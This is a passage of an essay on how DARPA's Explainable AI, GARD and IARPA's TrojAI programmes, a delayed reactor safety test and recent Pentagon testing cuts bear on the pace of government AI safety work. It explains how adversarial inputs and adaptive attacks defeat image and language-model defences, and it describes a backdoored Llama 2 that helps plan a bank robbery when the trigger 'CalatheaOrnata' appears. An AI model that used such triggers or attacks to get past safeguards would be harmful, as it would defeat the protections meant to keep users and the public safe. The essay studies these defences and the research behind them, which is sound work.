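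The team's first experiment with StarCraft II had limited success because the game was too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. For the final experiment, they built a small game where players could choose when to use an AI helper. They made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds. One fault appeared whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

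Players did better after they saw the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the area where the helper failed. The planted faults followed simple rules, which made them far easier to explain than most real ones. Even so, some players understood the explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail like that. Others said the helper was scared of big enemies.

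Later work on explanations in general is less encouraging. In *Are Model Explanations Useful in Practice*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) found that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with peer reviewers. They blame methods optimised for narrow technical targets that had little connection to the intended use. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in a study with 69 participants, warn that the usual test of understanding, asking people to predict what an AI will do, can give misleading results. For instance, counting correct predictions treats a near miss the same as a wild error.

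### Plans that the managers dropped

DARPA set milestones years in advance. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), the psychology team would deliver a report on theories of explanation after 12 months and a computational model after 24. In the second phase, the other teams would test their systems on common problems.

The psychologists produced descriptive models instead of the computational model, which Gunning and colleagues called "a bridge too far". The descriptive models helped the other teams design their user studies. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists publications by team members up to 2023, several of them about how to test AI systems that people work with.

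The managers gave up the common problems because they came to value variety more than direct comparison. Teams could then follow their own ideas, but nobody could rank the eleven approaches on the same task. The evaluators scored the design of each team's user study instead.

DARPA had also expected a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, since the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain. But the teams found cases where explanation improved accuracy, so part of a programme for understanding AI also made AI slightly more capable. For example, a Berkeley technique that checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training raised accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 percent.

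The retrospective concludes that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, that the most effective teams combined computer science with psychology or design, and that the field still needs better measures. It also concludes that the programme laid a foundation for later research, but its authors had a stake in that judgement because they include both of the programme's managers and the head of its evaluation team. The papers XAI funded are better evidence of its influence.

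### Who paid for network dissection

Gunning's 2017 slides include network dissection, a method for looking inside image-recognition networks. The MIT researchers who developed it belonged to an XAI team under the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. David Bau, then a doctoral student, was one of the main developers.

Each layer of such a network contains hundreds of units, and each unit responds strongly to some parts of some images. The researchers used images with labelled regions and looked for units that responded most strongly to regions with a particular label, such as horse or painting. They then mixed a layer's units together mathematically without changing the network's accuracy. The mixed units matched fewer labels. One network can therefore be much harder to interpret than another that is equally accurate, so researchers have to measure interpretability separately.

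This work began before DARPA's programme funded it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues published *Network Dissection* in April 2017, a month before XAI began. They thank the National Science Foundation, a Pentagon fellowship programme and several companies, but not XAI. An extended version from that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), lists an XAI contract first among its sources of funding.

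The group's next step, also with XAI money, was to change the units as well as observe them. *GAN Dissection* (2018) studied networks that generate images. In about ten minutes, a person could identify 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that accompanied visible flaws. The researchers switched those units off, and people preferred the repaired images to the originals 72 percent of the time. Switching off 20 units at random made no difference. Many interpretability experiments still follow this pattern. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also acknowledge the programme's support.

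Bau then moved on to language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's processing of a sentence so that it lost the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that did were in particular early and middle layers.

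They tested the finding by editing those layers. One edit made GPT-2 XL describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a physician without changing its description of another physicist's field. Several rival methods made the model describe the other physicist as a biologist or a medical scientist. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests this editing method and three later ones that build on the same finding.

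The paper's acknowledgements list XAI, a second DARPA programme and an AI alignment grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. They also thank Bill Ferguson, who led the Raytheon BBN team. XAI had therefore helped a group that began with image classifiers to study the inside of a language model, a subject that hardly existed when DARPA wrote its plan. The acknowledgements do not show how much each funder paid or what would have happened without the money. Since network dissection began without XAI, some of the later work would probably have gone ahead anyway.

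### Interpretability research in companies

Company researchers took up similar questions in the same years. In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues at Google published a test of whether a network relies on a given human concept. Chris Olah and colleagues published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018. Bau's group cited both in *GAN Dissection*. Olah later moved to OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic. In December 2021, his group there published a framework for analysing language models, which the paper on editing facts also cites.

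Most XAI teams asked what to tell a user about a decision, whereas Olah's group wanted to work out how the network computed it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes Olah's comparison of a network's parameters to a compiled program that runs on an exotic machine. On that view, the researcher's job is to reverse-engineer the program. An explanation that satisfies a user may not help with this, because it can be persuasive and still leave out most of what the network does.

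Bau's group was closer to Olah's than to most of the other XAI teams. Its researchers acknowledged that network dissection would miss a concept represented jointly by several units. By 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were addressing this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a layer's activity into more interpretable features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses one framework for both single neurons and these features, and *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) cites papers by both Bau's and Olah's groups.

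The companies had far more computing power and better models to study. Druce and colleagues wanted to test MuZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, but it needed so much computing power that they could run it only on a simple pole-balancing task. Meng and colleagues edited two models that anyone could download, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, but OpenAI kept its weights private, and faster contracts would not have given university researchers access to them.

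### Delay or choice of aim

The two years of planning and contracting did little harm. Company research was only getting started in 2017 and 2018, so DARPA was early. If the programme had begun a year sooner, it would have delivered the same studies of image classifiers and game-playing agents earlier, but alignment researchers would have learned little more from them.

The programme's aim explains much more. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will act as intended in untested situations, including ones where it could gain by deceiving people. XAI researchers took the system's purpose for granted and studied whether users understood its decisions. Gunning and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the "AI apocalypse" had faded to "a distant curiosity", and managers who believed this had no reason to redirect the programme towards preventing one. In the simple model of the safety margin,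 research with a different aim barely changes T_S, the time that the necessary safety work takes, however quickly officials sign the contracts.

DARPA's aim was reasonable in 2016. An analyst who trusts a wrong label can do real harm, and the military wanted software of this kind. No language model could yet deceive people skilfully, so nobody could experiment on one that did. A programme aimed at alignment might have produced mostly theory for its first few years, as Nora Belrose says alignment researchers did before GPT-3.

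The long cycle did prolong DARPA's choice of subject. DARPA chose the two problem areas, data analysis and autonomous systems, in 2016, and they still defined the programme in 2021, after GPT-3 had appeared. But the managers had already shown that they could drop a milestone, and Bau's group turned to language models without waiting for a new programme. Other teams could probably have done the same if the managers had wanted them to. The user studies also gave the managers results that were easy to understand, so they had little reason to look for another subject.

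AI Forge, DARPA's new programme, has an aim closer to alignment than XAI's. NSF wants the programme's interpretability research to go beyond explanations in routine settings. One problem GovSignals lists is how to detect a system's emerging failures early enough to act and establish what caused them. Delay matters more to AI Forge than it did to XAI. Nine months between a call for proposals and the first research did little harm in 2017, because the teams were studying systems that stayed relevant for years. AI Forge's teams will work on frontier models, which developers now replace within months.

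## DARPA's GARD programme on deceptive inputs

While the Explainable AI teams were still at work, DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme more obviously relevant to safety. GARD dealt with adversarial inputs, which are images, sounds or other data that someone has altered to make an AI system fail. The prompts people use to get round a language model's safeguards are also adversarial inputs, so a general defence would have been useful far beyond the military.

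### Why defences kept failing

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the usual example, a stop sign with alterations that would not confuse a human driver. A self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

To make such an input, an attacker with a copy of the model calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly to make a wrong answer more likely and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. A person may not notice the changes. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which reports that such changes could often reduce a system with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

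Most defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. For example, compressing a picture as a JPEG removes fine detail, including much of an attacker's noise. But an attacker who knows about the compression can look for noise that survives it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Segment and Complete*, with funding from GARD. They added an adversarial patch, a square pattern computed to mislead the system, to each of 1,000 photographs and scored how well the system found and labelled the objects. The scores are out of 100, for patches 100 pixels wide.

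| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing the image | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Training on attacked images | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression and smoothing seemed to undo most of the damage from deceptive inputs, but they barely helped once the attacker took them into account.

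The team's own defence, in the last row, uses a second network to mark pixels that look like part of a patch. The software then extends the marked area to a full square and blacks it out before the main system processes the picture. When the researchers trained the second network only on a fixed set of attacked pictures, the score under adaptive attack was 18.7. Training it further on patches made to fool it raised the score to 40.5, and adding the step that extends the marked area to a square raised it to 44.0.

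### Four years of targets

DARPA published its solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), on 12 February and gave applicants until 11 April. The agency wanted a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them. Teams would spend the first 12 months of the 48-month programme on single cameras or microphones, the next 18 on several sensors at once, and the last 18 on combinations such as sound with video.

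The solicitation also fixed numerical targets for each phase. Let N be a system's accuracy with no attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA then calculated two scores:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

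| Target (share recovered / improvement) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

By these formulas, Liu and colleagues' defence recovered 0.86 of the lost performance and did about seven times as well as training on attacked images. Those results beat the Phase 2 targets for images, though the recovery falls short of 0.95. The comparison is rough, because DARPA judged the teams on its own scenarios.

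The last target for sound and video was a defence 100 times as good as the existing one on the first measure. A defence that restores all the lost accuracy scores 1 on that measure, so the target could be met only if the existing defence recovered 1 percent or less of the lost accuracy. DARPA did not treat the numbers as final, and said it would also consider matters such as how much computing a defence needed. It also warned that researchers could inflate one simpler measure by testing a weak defence against a weak attack.

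Inventing new attacks was outside the programme's scope. Teams tested their defences against published attacks, and the evaluators added others as they appeared. This kept the money on defence, but a system that withstands every published attack may still fail against an attacker who studies it. The rule still allowed researchers to adapt known attacks to a new defence, as Liu and colleagues did.

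SiliconANGLE's *Intel and Georgia Tech join DARPA program to thwart attacks* (2020) reports that Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced their award on 9 April 2020. This was almost 14 months after the solicitation. DARPA had told applicants to assume a start on 1 December 2019, and other teams may have begun before Intel and Georgia Tech. The manager who had set up the programme left DARPA unexpectedly, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor, took over shortly before work began.

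### What the teams made and who uses it

DARPA released GARD's main tools to the public on 21 December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Armory, built by the contractor Two Six Technologies, lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences and get repeatable results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, began at IBM before GARD. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). Google contributed a set of deliberately broken defences for people to practise on.

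The fourth release was APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). The team, at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, printed 60 patches designed to make a system detect something that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones in summer 2019, before GARD's planned start.

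The patches worked much less well when printed than when inserted digitally. Those designed against one common detection system made it see the intended object 50 percent of the time in digital form, but only 17 percent of the time in photographs of the printed versions. They still made it see some false object in 43 percent of the photographs. Liu and colleagues later tested their defence on 138 photographs from the collection, and the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to three (7.97 to 2.17 percent). The evidence from real objects is thin because these numbers are so small.

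In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative interview recorded the year before GARD ended, Draper said he hoped a self-sustaining community would take over the tools. He did not expect any defence to last for ever, and he wanted developers to share a toolbox so that new defences would reach them quickly, much as security updates do.

IBM's toolbox has come closest to this. It moved to a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, and *Auto-ART* (2026) still cites it as a source of attacks and defences for automated testing. The original Armory code is no longer used outside the programme's own teams. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page of statistics on the project, lists 2,030 changes by 27 contributors. Three people made more than half of those changes, and there were none in the latest year counted. Two Six rebuilt the software in a simpler form, with funding from DARPA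 and an Army contract, according to *Armory-library*.

In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had also given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek did not name a weapon or other system that used them. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

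### How robust AI systems are now

Nobody has solved the problem of deceptive inputs. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that even resistance to tiny changes in images remained largely unsolved after a decade of work. This is the simplest version of the problem, because the attacker may change each pixel only slightly and the model's mistakes are easy to count.

Exaggerated results are now easier to catch because researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, most were over ten percentage points less robust than reported, according to *Auto-ART*. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models, published from 2018 to 2024, on a public ranking for one such test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

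*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record by about three points, mostly by using more computation. It also found that people score only about 90 percent on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth of them have changed so much that the old label no longer fits. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal on that test, but the record was still well below the human score.

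Classifiers are harder to defend on larger photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), one of the more robust classifiers identifies 75.0 percent of ordinary photographs and 53.6 percent after an attack that changes each pixel by less than 2 percent of its range. Another falls to 38.8 percent. Even if the attack would have reduced an undefended system's accuracy to zero, the better of the two recovers at most about 0.71 of the lost accuracy. GARD's target for 2023 or 2024 was 0.95, although its scenarios differed.

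Language models make the problem harder to define and to solve. An attacker can send any text, so there is no equivalent of the limit on how much an attack can change each pixel of an image. Researchers often have to use another model to classify answers as harmful, and that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. The best attacks often come from people instead of automated searches, which makes it difficult to train a defence against the worst case. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat some of the tests.

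Defences for language models have failed much as image defences did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), another paper Carlini co-wrote, found that several gave essentially no protection once attackers adapted to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites successful attacks on 12 defences in one study and on all eight tested in another. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the bypass reported in June, but blocking a known attack is easier than withstanding attackers who adapt to the defence. Government researchers' attempts to break the classifier were therefore more informative.

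Rando and colleagues also consider the more hopeful views that newer models are harder to attack on average and that several imperfect safeguards together may keep the number of failures tolerable. They reply that the worst case has hardly improved, and that a rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable. Companies can still reduce ordinary misuse a great deal with safeguards that a determined expert could break.

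### A hard problem or a slow programme?

Researchers outside GARD did not solve the problem either, which suggests that slow contracting was not the main obstacle. Companies had money, large models and a commercial reason to protect them, and university groups around the world worked on the same tests. Eliminating the 14 months between solicitation and award would have brought GARD's results forward by 14 months at most, and those results did not include a general defence.

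The field also lacks a theory of how much protection a defence gives. Draper pointed out that cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI defence. Without such a theory, researchers propose a defence, someone breaks it, and they try again. Faster paperwork would do little to speed this up, because each attempt depends on the result of the one before.

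GARD's plan may have limited the programme more than its start-up delay did. The solicitation required work on still images plus sound or video, and made text optional. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with a year or more of the programme left, and attacks on language models soon became a much larger concern. Part of GARD's subject remained relevant, because researchers who test language models now apply what they learned about adaptive attacks from work on images.

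The programme also complicates the argument about measurable research. Robustness to small changes in images is among the easiest problems in AI safety to measure, and its clear scores attracted a great deal of work. But researchers could also score well by testing against weak attacks, until others repeated the tests with stronger ones.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a related programme called TrojAI. A trojan is a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In one poisoned version of the language model Llama 2, the trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. The model objected to a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the request included the trigger.

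Trojan detection is closer to alignment than most of GARD's work, since a model with a trojan can pass ordinary tests and misbehave later. Unlike misalignment, a trojan is planted on purpose, so evaluators know which models have one and can score the detectors.

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the first briefing for applicants was in February 2019, the solicitation followed in May and work began in 2020. NIST and other evaluators trained sets of clean and poisoned models, gave the teams some of each to practise on and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted software to identify the poisoned models, and a public leaderboard ranked it.

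The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents and software that detects malicious files. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme and added work on removing trojans, partly because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Research on large language models could begin only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and a round on them followed in April 2024.

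Two kinds of detector did best. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well as models grow. The other searches for an input that would trigger a hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was more successful on larger models.

In the April 2024 round, the four best detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. Evaluators then tried them on a dozen models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case performance dropped to roughly that of random guessing. A similar change had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a perfect score on one set of trojans is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

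TrojAI researchers also tried newer interpretability methods. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect when a trojan was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.998 when the bad output came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come at any later point. Sparse autoencoders did not isolate the trojan in a comparison of one clean and one poisoned model.

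Some clean models had faults that looked like trojans. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit that just as well as a planted trigger. Detectors built to find sabotage raised false alarms over these faults, but the alarms were useful because they could reveal ordinary safety flaws.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan from a model and be sure it is gone. They consider the older detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, which have too many possible triggers to search. TrojAI did little or no work on models with more than seven billion parameters, on reasoning models or on agents. Reese and colleagues wrote that the programme seemed to be ending too soon, and that other DARPA and IARPA programmes planned to continue the work. DARPA's AI Forge again includes resistance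 to deliberate attacks, and the president's budget request for 2025 included an extra $310 million for AI Forward, a wider DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI.

### Three programmes compared

| | Explainable AI | GARD | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | August 2016 | February 2019 | May 2019 |
| Research under way | May 2017 | By April 2020 | 2020 |
| End | 2021 | 2024 | Late test rounds in 2024, final report in January 2026 |
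| OpenAI's main language model at the call | None yet | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| By the end | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Reasoning models and agents |
| What lasted | Methods for studying the inside of networks | IBM's toolbox and APRICOT | Sets of poisoned models and ways to test detectors |

Each programme took about five years or more from the call for proposals to its end, although useful results came sooner. GARD released its tools after 34 months, and TrojAI ran its first test after 13. Setting up the contracts took a modest part of that time. The larger difficulty was that AI changed so much during the research that, by the end of each programme, most of its evidence was about systems no longer at the frontier.

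The managers could respond to some of this. DARPA dropped milestones in Explainable AI, and IARPA added language models and trojan removal to TrojAI. The programmes' lasting results were mostly methods, data and software that other people could apply to newer systems. The programmes deserve only part of the credit for these, since network dissection, IBM's toolbox and the APRICOT photographs all existed before the research contracts began.

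This evidence does not establish that government management caused either the disappointing results or the good ones. Testing that would require similar teams working on the same problems under private management, and nobody set up such a comparison. Researchers outside GARD are a rough comparison group, and they did not solve the problem either. But the two groups overlapped, because Google, IBM and Intel worked on GARD and many university researchers had several sources of funding.

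The agencies' choice of problems also makes a fair comparison difficult. DARPA and IARPA look for risks that others neglect. Draper thought Silicon Valley had done little work on defences because most of its AI products were not yet critical to anyone's safety. If an agency picks neglected and difficult problems, its programmes will fail more often than a company's, however well officials run them.

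All three programmes also published much of their work and paid universities and companies to do it. Researchers on a classified state project would face clearance and secrecy rules that most of these teams did not, so the project could be considerably slower. The three histories give some idea of how long state-funded safety research takes, but they don't show whether the same procedures would have delayed capability work more.

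## Which work is exempted when a government is in a hurry

Officials in a hurry can often waive some of the rules that slow a government project. They can skip competitive bidding, hire people outside the normal procedure, or let work start before the paperwork is complete. Governments tend to grant these waivers to their top priority, while other projects follow the ordinary rules.

In the earlier example, if nothing slows either one, the dangerous capability arrives in year 4 and the safety work finishes in year 5. Suppose government rules make everything take 1.5 times as long, and the government then exempts some of the work.

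| Exempt from the rules | Capability arrives | Safety work finishes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | year 6 | year 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Capability work | year 4 | year 7.5 | −3.5 |
| Safety work | year 6 | year 5 | +1 |
| Both | year 4 | year 5 | −1 |

If only capability work is exempt, the capability exists for three and a half years before the safety work is done. That is worse than applying the rules to everyone or having no rules at all. So anyone who counts on government to be slow has to assume that it will stay slow even on the work it most wants done.

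Testing is especially vulnerable to exemptions, because often it takes place before a system goes into use only because a rule requires it. If officials see the test as the cause of the delay, they can waive the rule. The safety work may then be skipped or put off until the system is in use, rather than just slowed.

### A reactor test that came ten years late

Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, describes how the two duties came into conflict during the 1960s, when companies began to order much larger reactors. If a cooling pipe broke in one of these reactors, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive material in the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency system had to get water to the fuel before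 that happened, and nobody had fully tested such a system under the conditions of a major accident.

For the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), the AEC planned to have its contractor, Phillips Petroleum, build a small reactor in the Idaho desert and cut off its cooling water to see what would happen. The programme began in 1963, and the staff expected to run the test in the winter of 1968, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024). LOFT ran its 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985 (Idaho National Laboratory, *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*). By mid-1971, about seven years before the first scenario, eleven nuclear power plants were operating and the AEC was reviewing more than fifty applications.

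The two histories describe five causes of delay.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| New fuel, 1965 | Manufacturers chose a different metal casing for their fuel, so Phillips had to redesign the test reactor to match |
| New aim, 1967 | The AEC decided to test emergency cooling instead of watching an unchecked accident, and the redesign virtually halted construction for two years |
| Contractor | By the AEC's account, Phillips failed to recruit the engineers the project needed |
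| Quality rules | The AEC set such high standards for parts that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps |
| Money | Officials held back funds that Congress had already approved |

The first two were probably unavoidable. Regulators would have learned little from a test with the wrong fuel, and both they and the research managers thought the new aim was essential. In September 1967, after the change of aim, Phillips planned to begin tests with a nuclear core in May 1971, already two or three years late. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the most important nuclear experiments to begin until late 1974. Management problems and the quality rules caused much of this second delay.

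Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development and safety research at the AEC, blamed Phillips. Many of the Idaho scientists blamed Shaw, and the Idaho National Laboratory history largely supports their view. Shaw had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy, and with good reason wanted the navy's quality standards at the test site. Another test reactor there had lost a year after an accident ruined a large cooling pipe, and its staff later found that someone had installed the control drives backwards. A faulty part could also spoil an experiment's results.

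In June 1968 Phillips argued that a reactor built to have an accident did not need to meet commercial plant standards. The company was in effect asking for an exemption for a safety experiment, and Shaw's division refused.

Walker thinks tight budgets were perhaps not the main reason for LOFT's delay. The project's funding rose gradually, though so did its costs. The shortage more clearly hurt other safety research on the same type of reactor, where annual spending fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Shaw was also developing the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's commissioners and their congressional oversight committee gave the breeder top priority, so Shaw moved safety funds to it when money ran short. The AEC's regulators needed the test results but had no research budget of their own. The president's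 budget office asked why the AEC wanted to spend more on safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe.

The AEC let power companies build and run reactors before anyone had done the main experiment on their emergency cooling, and its regulators thought licences should not have to wait until every question was answered. This had an effect similar to a waiver, though the AEC did not formally waive a safety rule. Meanwhile, the experiment that was supposed to inform those reactors had to meet the strictest standards. The regulators did hold firm in opposing large reactors in cities.

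A smaller experiment showed how much the delay mattered. In late 1970, Idaho researchers simulated a broken pipe in a model reactor with a nine-inch, electrically heated core. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was crude, with one cooling loop where a power plant has two to four, but the result surprised its designers. Soon afterwards, an AEC official admitted that staff had dismantled the equipment to build a better version and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the 12 researchers on related work were about to lose their jobs.

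The AEC at first kept the results from the public and the congressional committee. When they came out in 1971, the AEC's chairman asked the budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million, though another AEC official thought the work needed $30 million or $40 million more. In June the AEC issued new cooling requirements that took effect immediately, without the usual comment period. They forced some plants to run at slightly lower power.

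So the AEC could waive its own procedures to issue a safety rule, and did so within weeks. Walker thinks the commissioners hurried mainly for political reasons, to reassure the public and keep licences moving. Nobody could have known in 1970 that the doubts about emergency cooling could be resolved, but they eventually were, so the AEC's gamble on licensing first did not end in the disaster its critics feared.

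The AEC later separated the two jobs. Its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who then left, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In 1975 a separate regulator replaced the AEC. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of the break-up, finds that reactors whose operating licences spent 10 percent longer under review had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events. The study controls for many other differences between reactors, but the reviews were not assigned at random. If the relationship is causal, it is evidence that a slow government procedure can improve safety. But the procedure was a safety review, so the regulators were doing safety work during the delay.

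### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over faulty weapons. Its staff oversee tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and the director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that he expected this to save more than $300 million a year. He also wrote that the office had functions the law did not require, which were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly.

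Before its staff was cut, the Pentagon's testing office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower count at the time, 94 staff including 82 civilians. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, so the Pentagon had by then reversed a small part of the cut.

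The office also oversaw fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, there were almost four programmes per civilian post in early 2026, up from about two before the cuts.

Staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, some in areas they did not know well. They also said troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The end of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff had an interest in a larger office, and GAO describes a greater risk but names no weapon that failed. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

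Hegseth's order spared only the functions that a statute required, so the cuts were deepest where the law gave the office the least protection. The law also does not explicitly place the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons under the office's oversight. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Some of the office's staff suspected that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid testing.

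A legal duty doesn't fully protect work either. Congress ordered a report, due within 60 days, on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. By the end of July, the office's public annual reports had also disappeared from its website, according to the letter.

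Testing can slow a programme down, especially when it comes at the end and engineers have to redesign something. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but according to the letter from Congress, it had carried out none of them by August. Earlier testing would have been another way to save time without giving up the independent check.

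### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth applied similar reasoning to AI on 9 January 2026, in a strategy memorandum for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment. The surrounding passage is about deploying AI quickly, so AI researchers would naturally take "imperfect alignment" to mean that models do not behave as intended, but in a memorandum it could also mean that departments do not fully agree.

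The passage on waivers is clearer. It lists contracting, hiring, security approvals for software, and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not in a statute. It can also send other obstacles to senior officials for an immediate decision. In a speech that month, Hegseth called such barriers operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

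The same memorandum orders special hiring and pay for AI staff and sets a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Managers must report each month on how fast they deploy AI, and other measures will track how much people use it and how it affects their missions. The memorandum also calls for a benchmark of "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, but includes no measure of how often a model fails or doesn't follow instructions. A manager who skipped a month of testing would therefore improve the reported figures, and any resulting harm might not appear in them.

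A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". That is a fair reading of the board's powers, but they could also help safety staff. A team that needed secure computing to test a model could ask the board to waive a contracting rule, and the special hiring terms could bring in evaluators as easily as engineers. Whether this happens depends on who applies and what the board values, and outsiders may not be able to tell, because the memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its decisions.

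The strategy is also only partial evidence about a state takeover of frontier AI, because the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies have already trained. It shows which rules officials were willing to waive to deploy those models. In a state project, the same officials might also decide whether to waive a test before the next training run. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have little protection against such waivers, because its advice isn't binding.

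### How the Navy handled its reactors

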